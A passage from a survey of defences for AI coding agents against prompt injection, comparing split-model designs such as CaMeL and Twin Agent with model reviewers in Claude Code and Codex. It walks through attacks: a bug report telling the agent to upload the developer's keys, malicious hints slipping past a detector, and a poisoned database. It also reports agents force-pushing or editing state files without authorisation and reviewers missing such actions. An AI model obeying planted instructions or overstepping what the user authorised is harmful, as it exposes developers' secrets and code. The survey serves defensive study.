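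Progent's model keeps reading as the agent works, so it can adapt when the task changes, but an attacker's text can also reach it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that such text could lead an update to loosen the rules. The solver blocks such updates without approval, but it compares each new policy only with the last one, so it can't detect a first policy that is too broad.

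The first draft of the rules is quite likely to be broad if the task is vague. "Fix issue 212" doesn't name any files, and a cautious reading may leave out the file that contains the bug. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* raises the same problem for another system that derives permissions from a written task, and adds that a manipulated prompt may request more than the user intended. The models that chose unnecessarily powerful tools might also write unnecessarily broad rules, although those experiments didn't test this.

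Rules also go out of date. If the date library switches to a different test runner, an allowlist that names `npm test` will block the new one until someone updates the list. Renaming a folder can have the same effect. If the developer allows a little more after each refusal, the policy will gradually broaden, and the original security test results will no longer apply to it.

Published evaluations tend to miss this drawback because they test a fixed policy for a short time. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds no agreed way to evaluate least privilege for agents, and recommends measuring false denials, delay and the burden on users as well as prevented attacks. Jing's longest test ran for 24 hours, and the study leaves policy changes over months of real use to future work.

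## Splitting the agent into trusted and untrusted parts

A policy engine checks the calls a model proposes, but by then the model has already read the attacker's text, and a planted instruction can trigger any call the rules allow. Another approach is to split the agent so that the part with access to tools never reads that text. OpenSSH's privilege separation uses the same idea.

### Two models and a controller

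Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two models. The privileged model takes requests from the user and calls tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools, and the designer assumes that an attacker could take it over at any moment. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them. If the user asks for a summary of their latest email, this happens:

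1. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the user sees the summary.

The privileged model sees only the variable names. If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, the quarantined model may follow it, but it can only produce a bad summary. Willison allowed one exception, in which the quarantined model may pass back a choice from a fixed list, such as "bug" or "feature request", after the controller has checked that the answer is on the list.

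Willison called his solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and the protection fails if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. It also treats whatever the user types as trusted, so it would not have helped the Anthropic employee who pasted in a phished prompt.

### CaMeL's programs and labels

The two-model pattern has another gap. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model makes the right plan, but the quarantined model has to find the address, and an instruction hidden in the notes can get it to return the attacker's address. The assistant then follows the plan and sends the document to the attacker.

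Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind described this flaw in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and built a system called CaMeL to fix it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it would handle a request to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

1. The privileged model sees only the request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the email, asks the quarantined model for the address and sends the reminder there.
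2. CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which tags each value with its source and with who may read it. Because the address comes from the email, it inherits the email's untrusted status.
3. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares these tags with the policy for that tool. Fetching email is always allowed, but sending it requires a trusted recipient. If the address is unknown, CaMeL can ask the user.

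CaMeL calls its tags "capabilities", although they describe data, whereas Hardy's tickets give a program the power to do something.

The tags follow the rules of information-flow control, a much older method of tracking data through a computer system. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set these rules out for agents. If a value *z* comes from *x* and *y*, its label is

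label(*z*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*)

where ⊔ means the least restrictive label that covers both. Trusted combined with untrusted gives untrusted, and public combined with secret gives secret. Two policies then cover most tool calls. A consequential action may go ahead only if the agent decided on it in a trusted context, and a tool that sends data out may send it only to people with permission to read it.

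#### What CaMeL guarantees

If the labels and policies are correct, text in an email, however persuasive, can't add a step to the program or make it send data to a recipient the policy forbids. It can't add a step because the privileged model wrote the program before anyone opened the email.

The guarantee doesn't cover whether what the quarantined model returns is true, so an attacker can still plant a false meeting time or a misleading summary. It also depends on the user and the tools being trustworthy. Someone has to write and update the policies, and Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that this burdens users and can tire them.

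Much of CaMeL's protection appears to come from its policy checks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with these checks switched off, which left only the separation between the models. In one category of attack, using the model MiMo-v2.5, 138 of 141 injections succeeded. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but task completion fell sharply.

Without the checks, the privileged model can undo the separation. One task in the rerun was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a loop that took each instruction from the file and called the matching tool, so the file's author controlled the tools.

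#### What CaMeL costs

Estimates of how much the split reduces task completion depend heavily on the model. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the AgentDojo benchmark. CaMeL reduced attack success from 41.5% to zero, but task completion fell from 61.9% to 30.9%. To save computing time, they let CaMeL's privileged model make only 3 attempts instead of the usual 10. They put the completion rate in CaMeL's own paper at about 35%.

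The drop in completed tasks is smaller for newer models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found an average drop of 21.6 percentage points across all the models it tested, but 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models generally seem better at working within CaMeL's restrictions. Even so, most developers would find it hard to accept an agent completing 13 fewer tasks in every 100.

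CaMeL also uses more tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. With GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as without a defence, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). That paper proposes a cheaper competing defence, and its counts leave out the tokens that describe the tools. Some of the expense may be avoidable, because the quarantined model has the easier job and could be smaller and cheaper.

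### What a bug-fixing agent may learn from an issue

CaMeL's privileged model receives no information from the text that the quarantined model reads. But an agent fixing a bug needs information from the bug report. *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets four types of value pass from the quarantined side to the privileged side: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false answers, and choices from a list that the developer wrote.

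In their design, the agent would handle issue 212 like this:

1. A quarantined agent reads the stranger's report and a read-only copy of the project, and works out where the bug is. It returns only a file number and some line numbers, such as `{"file_index": 14, "lines": [88, 91]}`.
2. Ordinary code checks that the answer has this form. It then adds preset limits, such as the maximum size of the fix, and the command that runs the tests.
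3. A privileged agent looks up file 14 in a sorted list of the project's files and finds the date parser. It reads the code around those lines, edits it and runs the tests.

The instruction planted in the report, which says to upload the developer's keys, can't reach the privileged agent. The quarantined agent can send only numbers and choices from a list the developer wrote, and neither can carry the attacker's text. Even if the attacker takes over the quarantined agent completely, it can only send different numbers or choices.

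Wrong numbers can still do some harm. For example, they might lead the privileged agent to try to fix a password check that already works. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent deception. They give the example of a trading program that an attacker misleads by flooding social media with negative posts about a stock.

The design also covers only the text of the report. The privileged agent still reads source files and test output in full, so it would see an instruction planted in a code comment. Some of the attacks in the CapScope test were in these places.

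#### What the numbers leave out

The privileged agent isn't told that the library crashes on 29 February, and it doesn't get the error message, the steps that reproduce the crash or the result the reporter expected. The quarantined agent can save its evidence for a person to inspect, but the privileged agent can't read it. If one of the project's tests already fails on that date, the privileged agent can recover the missing detail from the test output. Otherwise it has to guess what is wrong from a couple of line numbers.

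Jacob and colleagues tested the approach on this kind of bug fixing and on two other tasks:

| Task | What crosses to the privileged side | Task completion, without and with the split | Attack success, without and with the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Two scores for each product review | 21.8%, 22.4% | 31.7%, 0% |
| Scheduling a meeting | Time slots from a fixed list | 90.0%, 91.0% | 63.0%, 0% |
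| Fixing a bug | A file number and line numbers | 49.7%, 14.6% | 94.3%, 0% |

Performance on shopping and scheduling did not drop, because a score or a time slot contains nearly everything the privileged agent needs. In bug fixing, successful repairs fell by about 70%. The team attributes this to the missing description, since bug reports explain problems in words. The test used 247 real reports from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark built from GitHub issues.

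The attack itself may have caused some of the loss. The reports given to the split agent apparently still contained it, and it told the agent to create an unrelated file instead of fixing the bug. If this sometimes led the quarantined agent to return the wrong location, the figures overstate the loss caused by the restriction alone. The model was Claude Sonnet 4, and a stronger one might infer more from the same numbers.

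### Prompt Flow Integrity and IsolateGPT

Some designs let more untrusted data through and ask the user when the result looks risky. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) divides the agent into a trusted part and an untrusted part with fewer privileges. The trusted part receives an identifier in place of each piece of untrusted text, much as in Willison's pattern. A guardrail intervenes when untrusted data is about to influence a privileged action. Kolluri and colleagues say it asks the user to authorise such uses.

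Kim and colleagues designed the guardrail partly for attacks that don't tell the agent to disobey the user. Suppose a developer asks an agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it. The agent's search returns a guide from a fake repository, and one of the guide's commands downloads the attacker's script. The agent is doing what the developer asked, so there is no conflict between the developer's instructions and the guide's for a model to notice.

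Prompt Flow Integrity reduced successful attacks to zero on both benchmarks that Kim and colleagues used. They also report a "secure utility rate", which combines task completion with resistance to attack. This rate doubled on AgentDojo, from 27.84% to 55.67%, and rose from 2.63% to 67.79% on AgentBench OS, a set of operating-system tasks that is closer to a coding agent's work. But the ordinary agent scored low on this measure largely because attacks on it succeeded, so the improvement doesn't show how much legitimate work the defence blocks.

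IsolateGPT, an earlier system, separates applications from each other. A central hub plans the task and gives each part to a "spoke", which holds one tool and has its own model. If a spoke unexpectedly tries to use another application, such as when an email tool requests shell access, IsolateGPT warns the user and requires approval. This limits what a malicious tool can reach. But the hub is also a language model, and Ji and colleagues showed in a smart-home demonstration that an attacker could get past IsolateGPT by poisoning a database it used.

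Ji and colleagues also report that IsolateGPT's task success fell by up to 34% on jobs that need several tools, and that it wrongly flagged up to 20% of harmless cases. They built a competing system, SEAgent, and so did Kim's team, which also reports beating IsolateGPT. Still, trouble with jobs that need several tools would matter for coding. Fixing issue 212 involves an issue tracker, a file editor and a test runner, so the agent would constantly cross between spokes. If it did everything through the shell instead, there would be only one spoke and nothing to separate.

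### Why coding strains these designs

Many office tasks have a plan that doesn't depend on what the agent reads. An assistant can decide to fetch an email, summarise it and display the summary before it knows what the email says. Debugging can rarely be planned this way. As Hu and colleagues point out, a coding agent has to inspect files, run commands, see what fails and revise its theory of the bug, so a plan written at the start soon stops being useful.

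A CaMeL-style program for issue 212 could ask the quarantined model which file to open and what the corrected code should be, then write the answer into the project. But the corrected code is free text from a model that has read the attacker's instructions, and the project will execute it. The interpreter would tag the code as untrusted, but the tag records only where the code came from, and the developer needs to know what it does. A policy that keeps untrusted text out of source files would block the repair, and one that allows it would also allow a back door.

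Someone also has to decide which parts of a project count as untrusted. Strangers may have written much of an open-source library and the packages it depends on. If the agent treats all of that code as untrusted, almost anything it reads will restrict what it can do next. If it trusts the repository, as Jacob and colleagues do, an attacker can put malicious instructions there.

#### Hints of 100 characters

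Hu and colleagues, including several of the researchers behind the restricted data types, tried a compromise. In Twin Agent, an Explore Agent reads the issue but can't run anything, while a Safe Agent edits the project and runs commands but can't read the issue. At each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a hint of up to 100 characters. For the date library, the hint could be "Parser crashes on 29 February; check the leap-year test."

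They tested this with GPT-5.2 on 232 bug reports containing planted instructions to create or delete a file:

| Design | Task completion | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary agent | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Two agents with no communication | 0% | 0% |
| Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |

The agent that was given no information about the issue fixed no bugs, but short hints restored the full completion rate. Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as the ordinary agent.

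The improvement requires giving up the guarantee. A destructive shell command fits in 100 characters, so the protection depends on a detector that screens each hint and on the Safe Agent's resistance to short instructions. Hu and colleagues say that strong recent models usually follow injections only when they are long. When they allowed longer hints, the agent fixed more bugs but also became easier to attack.

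Hu and colleagues then used their knowledge of the system to attack it. They had another model write the most persuasive malicious hints it could, and planted text in the report telling the Explore Agent to copy one out. The Explore Agent always complied when tested on its own. In full runs, malicious hints got past the detector in 57 of the 232 cases, and the Safe Agent eventually carried out the attack in 11 of them, or 4.7% of all cases. The team reran each of those 11 attacks five times and none succeeded again, which suggests that the successes were partly luck, but an attacker can try many times by filing many issues. The team did not test attacks that adapt over several turns, because they would have cost too much to run.

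### Counting the approvals a guarantee saves

Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, argue that the usual comparisons are unfair to designs with provable limits. Researchers typically count a task as failed if the protected agent needs an exception to its policy, but they let the unprotected agent do anything without approval. In practice, an unprotected agent would stop to ask the developer for approval before each consequential action. If some of those actions are provably safe from prompt injection under a policy, the developer doesn't have to approve them.

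They propose two measures. Let *v* be the number of actions in a task that need a person's approval because the policy can't clear them.

- Human-in-the-loop load = the sum of *v* over all the tasks the agent completes.
- Task completion within *k* approvals, or TCR@*k* = tasks completed with *v* ≤ *k* ÷ all tasks.

Suppose an agent attempts five tasks. It completes four of them, which need 0, 0, 1 and 3 approvals, and fails the fifth. Its load is 4. Its completion rate is 40% with no approvals, 60% with at most one per task, and 80% with at most three.

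Kolluri and colleagues compared four agents on AgentDojo. The first asks for approval before every consequential action. The second adds labels and policies, and asks only when an action breaks a policy. The third, FIDES, also hides untrusted text in variables. It can open a variable when it needs to, but its context then becomes untrusted and later actions may require approval. The fourth is their own system, Prudentia, which tells the model what the policies are so that it can plan around them. These are the results with GPT-5:

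| Agent | Completion with unlimited approvals | Completion with no approvals | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Labels and policies | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

Adding labels to the ordinary agent eliminated more than a fifth of the approvals without reducing the number of tasks it completed. Prudentia eliminated most of the remaining approvals and finished about twice as many tasks without help as the agent that always asks for approval.

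Prudentia's advantage was smaller with older models and partly reversed with GPT-4o, where FIDES completed more tasks without approval (50.3% against 42.5%) and had a lower load (7.8 against 23.8). But FIDES also completed fewer tasks overall, which lowers its load because the measure ignores failed tasks. In most failed runs, the agent kept attempting actions that broke the policy. The researchers assume a user would notice and stop it, but the user would have to answer some approval requests first.

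Prudentia was also expensive. With GPT-4o, it cost roughly 4 to 6 cents per task, about 4 to 10 times as much as the agent with labels alone. Kolluri and colleagues hadn't tried to reduce the cost.

#### Vouching for a text once

Prudentia reduces the number of approvals by prompting the user to endorse a text before the agent reads it. If a trustworthy email lists ten things to do, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. For issue 212, the developer would read the stranger's report and, if it looked harmless, endorse it. The agent could then act on it without further prompts.

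Developers may read a single report carefully, but one mistake now has larger consequences because a planted instruction they overlook becomes trusted text. Kolluri and colleagues report that no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, but this result depends partly on their assumption that a person would review and stop any harmful action that needed approval. Anthropic's paid testers usually failed to stop harmful actions.

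The strongest result doesn't depend on that assumption. On WASP, a benchmark of browser tasks on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site. Prudentia stopped every attack without needing any approvals, and it completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent with every model. However, the tasks only involved posting a comment or upvoting a post, which an agent can do without reading what anyone else has written. A coding agent on the same GitLab site would have to read the issue it was working on.

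Kolluri and colleagues also accept that these policies can replace approvals only as a defence against attacks. The policies don't detect when a model has misunderstood the task. If the agent decides on its own to wipe a test database, the policy would allow it because the agent made that decision in a trusted context. A developer who wants to catch overeager actions would have to keep some of the approval prompts that these designs remove.

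## Model reviewers in place of human approval

A model reviewer answers approval requests in place of the developer. It judges what an action would do rather than where the data behind it came from, so it can refuse overeager actions that the policies in split-model designs would allow. Anthropic's version is auto mode in Claude Code, and OpenAI's is Auto-review in Codex.

### Auto mode, one action at a time

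Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sets out the original design from March 2026, and the company's documentation covers later changes. When the model proposes an action, Claude Code goes through these steps:

1. It applies the developer's own rules. A narrow rule such as `npm test` lets the command run without review. Broad ones such as `Bash(python:*)` don't apply.
2. It allows actions that only read, and edits to files inside the project, apart from a few protected files. Anthropic reasons that developers can check these edits through version control.
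3. It sends almost everything else to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and calls to external tools. A fast filter answers yes or no in a single token and errs towards blocking.
4. If the filter flags the action, the reviewer takes a slower second look and reasons through the case before deciding.
5. If the second look also goes against the action, Claude Code returns a refusal to the agent, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block.

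In the issue 212 example, the agent edits the date parser without review. If it follows the planted instruction and proposes a command that uploads the developer's keys, the reviewer compares the command with the request to "fix issue 212" and should block it.

The reviewer works from written criteria, which in March included more than twenty default rules about what to block, followed by exceptions and guidance on reading the user's intent. Anything the agent decides on its own counts as unauthorised unless the user's words cover it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete branches on the shared server. The reviewer should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

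Developers can clear some blocks by replying in the conversation, but they have to be specific. According to Anthropic, a developer has to name the branch to let the agent overwrite its history, and "you can force-push" isn't enough. The reviewer also treats a message like "don't push" as a limit. But it rereads the conversation at every check, so the limit can disappear if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops that message.

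The default rules have also changed since March, when they blocked pushes straight to a project's main branch. By November they allowed pushes to any branch of the current repository except those that look like deployment targets, although the reviewer still checks what a push contains. Test results from March therefore apply to a somewhat different reviewer.

### Why the agent's explanations are withheld

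Claude Code sends the reviewer the developer's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except for simple reads and searches. It leaves out the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the reviewer so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. For example, an agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, and the reviewer might believe it. Withholding tool results keeps out most planted instructions. The reviewer never reads the stranger's report in issue 212, and it doesn't need the report to judge the agent's action, because nothing in the developer's request justifies sending keys to an unknown address.

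Anthropic also tried two other arrangements. When the reviewer received the explanations and tool results as well, it did worse on a set of overeager actions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

The missing material makes some decisions harder. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. The reviewer can judge a script that the agent has just written, because writing the file was a tool call. But the contents of a `setup.py` that was already in the project would normally reach the agent as a tool result, so the reviewer would know little more about it than a developer reading an approval prompt.

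The agent itself still reads tool results, so a separate scanner checks them first and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. Claude Code's reviewer also checks tasks before the agent hands them to helper agents, while it can still compare them with what the developer requested. Inside a helper, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so any task would look authorised.

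All of this relies on the developer's messages accurately stating what the developer wants. *Ajar* (2026) tested auto mode inside Claude Code because Anthropic hasn't released its source. When the researchers put the instruction to make a tool call in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call they presented. To get it to judge the calls themselves, they had to move the instruction to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation.

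A developer who pastes in a phished prompt, as the Anthropic employee did, may therefore appear to authorise the theft. Anthropic covers such cases with "hard denies", which are actions the reviewer should refuse even when the user asks for them, such as sending code or secrets to an outside address.

### Auto-review at the sandbox boundary

Codex runs most commands in a sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that acts only when the agent requests permission to go beyond the sandbox, for example to contact a blocked site, edit a file outside the permitted folders or call an external tool that requires approval. Turning on Auto-review leaves the sandbox's limits unchanged but has a model, instead of a person, decide whether to approve these requests.

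| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most shell commands, web requests and external tool calls | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or the approval settings |
| What the reviewer receives | The developer's messages, standing instructions, tool calls | The developer's messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and their results |
| What it doesn't receive | The agent's explanations, tool results | The agent's hidden reasoning |
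| After repeated refusals | Prompts return after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The turn stops after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

Codex's reviewer can use the tool results to check where a job number came from, but those results can also expose it to an attacker's text. Auto-review doesn't review anything that the sandbox allows. If the agent runs a command that deletes the project's source folder, auto mode would review the command, but Auto-review would not, because the sandbox lets the agent write to that folder.

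Claude Code users can combine auto mode with a sandbox. The agent then lists the sites that a command needs, and the reviewer judges the list together with the command. If the reviewer approves, that one command can reach those sites, so the developer doesn't have to add them permanently to the egress allowlist.

### OpenAI's 10,000 actions

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a snapshot based on Codex's use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and run without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user in manual mode. The reviewer approves 713 and denies 7. After 4 of the denials, Codex finds a safer way to continue, and after the other 3 it stops and asks the user.

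Interruptions fall from 720 to 3, a factor of 240, which is close to OpenAI's general estimate of 200. This reduction depends on the sandbox, which handles 93% of the actions before they reach the reviewer. If the sandbox didn't fit the project, the reviewer would have to check many more actions. In that case, OpenAI advises fixing the sandbox, for example by adding a folder the agent often needs, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve the same requests repeatedly.

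The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's staff had approved. The remaining 0.9% only approximates its false block rate, because staff may have approved some requests they should have refused.

Trębacz and colleagues mostly used synthetic cases to measure how well the reviewer stops dangerous actions:

- It denied 90.3% of overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers and irreversible operations.
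- It denied 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. Including injections that delete or tamper with data lowers this to 90.2%. OpenAI says the additional misses were mostly too minor to block.
- It denied at least one action in 96.1% of the cases in a test called MonitoringBench. This is an easier standard, because the denied action didn't have to be the harmful one.

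These results imply miss rates between about 1% and 10%, but OpenAI chose the cases and ran the tests. OpenAI also warns that Auto-review does not guarantee security. In its own attack exercises, testers and automated attackers misled the reviewer into approving commands. A model that hid its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox without review.

### How much 52 real actions can tell us

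In March 2026, Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data:

| Test | Fast filter alone | With the second look |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks on 10,000 real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look made auto mode much less disruptive, cutting false blocks from about 850 to 40. But it let through dangerous actions that the filter had caught, and misses on the synthetic leaks rose from 18 to 57.

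The 17% is about 9 of 52 actions, so luck could have changed it considerably. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate how much. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the sample size and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With 9 misses in 52, this gives a range of roughly 9% to 30%. With 57 in 1,000, it gives 4.4% to 7.3%.

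The wider range still accounts only for random variation. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out harm that nobody noticed. There are more synthetic leaks, but they may not resemble what agents do in practice.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the reviewer took this as permission to force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix worth its side effects. It considers a 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for people who had turned approval prompts off, but arguably worse for anyone who checks each action carefully.

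Because dangerous actions are rare, most of the blocks a developer sees can be mistakes even if the reviewer wrongly blocks only 0.4% of safe actions. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a block, and calls this evidence that auto mode is useful. But at a 0.4% rate, false blocks alone would affect about 10% of sessions if each session had 25 reviewed actions.

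The 0.4% may also understate how often the reviewer gets in the way. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 10,000 calls include file reads and project edits, which skip the reviewer. If they do, the rate among reviewed actions is higher.

### Testers, hired attackers and a competitor

When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that auto mode would become the default, it published three further tests.

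#### The same 1,053 commands

Anthropic gave the reviewer the dangerous commands from its study of 1,053 paid testers. The reviewer blocked 937 of them, or 89%, while the testers had refused 143. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had refused. Its block rate stayed flat however long the session had run.

The testers would have added little as a second check. The reviewer missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those, so using both would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943.

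The comparison leaves out false blocks, because Anthropic gives no figure for harmless commands in the same sessions. Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands the study used. If testers saw the same few commands many times, the 89% would be a less reliable guide to new ones.

#### The Apollo Research retest

Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. For example, before the agent pushes code to a repository, the reviewer is now told whether that repository is public.

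Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The overall figure includes attacks that Anthropic had studied while making its changes. If the miss rate for unseen attacks also started at 12%, the changes would have lowered it to about 8%. That is still a real improvement, and it suggests that Anthropic did more than patch the examples it received. But Anthropic didn't report in the announcement whether the stronger reviewer blocked more harmless work.

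#### The Trajectory Labs comparison

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in Claude Code and in Codex, a competitor's product. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 attack scenarios, kept them from Anthropic and ran each one ten times per model:

| | Attack success with checks off | Attack success with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
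| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude result is weak evidence for auto mode, because the models resisted nearly all of these attacks without a reviewer. Anthropic tested three Claude models with auto mode on. If the 0.09% success rate without it covers the same three, it represents about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts. Zero successes in 72 scenarios is also consistent with attacks working in up to about 4% of new scenarios.

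The measured effect is larger in Codex, where successful attacks fell by about 70%. But turning the checks off in Codex also removes the sandbox, so some of that drop may be due to the sandbox rather than the reviewer.

The ranking of the two products is harder to trust. Anthropic paid for the test and published it to support a product decision. Trajectory Labs used its own browser tools for both agents, so the test left out the safeguards in each company's browser software. Codex reviews external tool calls only when their labels or the settings require approval, so some attacks through these tools may not have reached its reviewer. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before the announcement, and Anthropic acknowledges that this could change the results. However, the way the attacks were developed gave Claude no obvious advantage, because Trajectory Labs developed them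 against an older Claude model, Claude Opus 4.7.

Later the same month, a security researcher published an attack on auto mode that worked in most of a small number of trials, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

### An 81% miss rate on ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the first independent evaluation of auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted targets or the level of risk was not. For instance, a request to cancel a job might not specify which of several similar jobs the user means.

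Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes the set-up in more detail. The four tasks were cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and clearing out stored build files. For each task, the team varied how specific the request was, how much the action could affect and whether the environment was low-risk or high-risk. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the work in auto mode. Claude Opus then judged whether the user had authorised each of the 253 actions that changed something, and people verified its judgements.

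The published counts and percentages imply this breakdown:

| | Reviewed | Skipped review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised, blocked | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Unauthorised, allowed | 64 | 51 | 115 |
| Authorised, blocked | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Authorised, allowed | 47 | 42 | 89 |

Auto mode let through 115 of 142 unauthorised actions, a miss rate of 81.0%. The actions that skipped review were all edits inside the project. The miss rate was highest, at 92.9%, when the task was to clear out build files. When the expected command wasn't available, the agent often edited the files that record the system's state, which auto mode allows without review. A developer could undo an edit to source code through version control, but changing one of these state files can have the same effect as running the missing command.

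Skipped edits explain only part of the result. The reviewer also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it did check. It blocked the other 30%, but it also blocked 32% of the authorised ones, so its decisions barely distinguished the two on these tasks. It seems to have responded to how dangerous an action looked. The overall miss rate fell from 94.4% for actions on a single target to 77.6% for those with the widest scope, and the rate of false blocks rose from 9.2% in low-risk environments to 34.8% in high-risk ones.

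Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their 81% miss rate and Anthropic's 17% to a different workload. Their requests concentrate on whether the user consented to an action, which was also the problem in most of the misses that Anthropic examined. Both tests therefore show the same weakness, and the miss rate depends on how often consent is in question. Neither figure is a good estimate for a typical developer, who will make both clear and ambiguous requests.

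A reviewer's miss rate is also uncertain because people often disagree about what an ambiguous request authorises, so the rate on such requests depends partly on who labels the actions. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people judged 106 changes that an agent might make in simulated office tasks and reached a clear majority on only 78.

The stress test also dates from April 2026. Anthropic has since changed the default reviewer from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 and given it more context, so it might do better on the same test now. But edits inside the project still skip review, except edits to protected files.

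### Defaults, tokens and delay

Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reported the launch of auto mode in March, when it was available only on Team plans and needed an administrator's approval. In August, Anthropic began making it the default for individual and Team plans. As of late November 2026, Anthropic lists it as the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, starting with version 2.1.283. Enterprise plans and API accounts still start in Manual mode on older versions.

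Manual mode is also the default for unattended automated runs and for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. Developers who have chosen another default keep it, and administrators can turn auto mode off. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, warns in particular about scheduled jobs, which can run with every credential connected to the account while a classifier approves their actions.

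Codex still sends approval requests to the user by default. Desktop users have to enable Auto-review in the settings and then select it, according to *权限*, the Chinese edition of OpenAI's permissions page. Within OpenAI, Auto-review already accounted for most of the tokens used in the Codex desktop app by the end of April.

Each auto mode check sends part of the conversation to a model, and the agent has to wait for the answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* predicts at most a small effect on token use, cost and delay. There appear to be no published measurements of the delay for either company's reviewer. If a check took two seconds, 200 checks would add less than seven minutes, while a developer would need about half an hour to read 200 prompts.

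Most individual and Team subscribers no longer pay for the reviewer's tokens. On Enterprise plans and API accounts, separate reviewer calls count towards usage. Anthropic is also moving the checks onto its servers, where they are part of the session's ordinary model requests, so there are no separate calls to count.

If the server fails to return a decision, Claude Code refuses the action, and after ten such failures in a row it can stop the agent's turn. A fault in the review service can therefore stop harmless work.

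## Measured side by side: security gained and work lost

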